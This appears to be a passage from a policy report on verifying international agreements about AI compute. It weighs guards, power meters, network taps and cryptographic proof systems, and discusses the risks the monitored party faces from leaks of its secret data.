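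The sampled design relies least on complicated parts that both sides have to trust, but it relies on guards for some of the security that electronics would otherwise provide. The isolated room, the cables and the data centre's walls all need protection for as long as the agreement lasts. Harack and colleagues conclude that every verification tool is imperfect and that states will often have to combine several with different weaknesses. A power meter and a network tap work well together, because someone who steals the meter's key still has to get past the tap to send the results of hidden work out of the building.

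The monitored party has fewer ways to recover from a mistake. Only three of the 141 flaws in the survey by Chaliasos and colleagues threatened the secrecy of the hidden data, but a software update can't undo a leak once a rival has seen the data. A state with valuable secrets might therefore insist on a proof system that has been in public use for years, even if a newer one is much faster.
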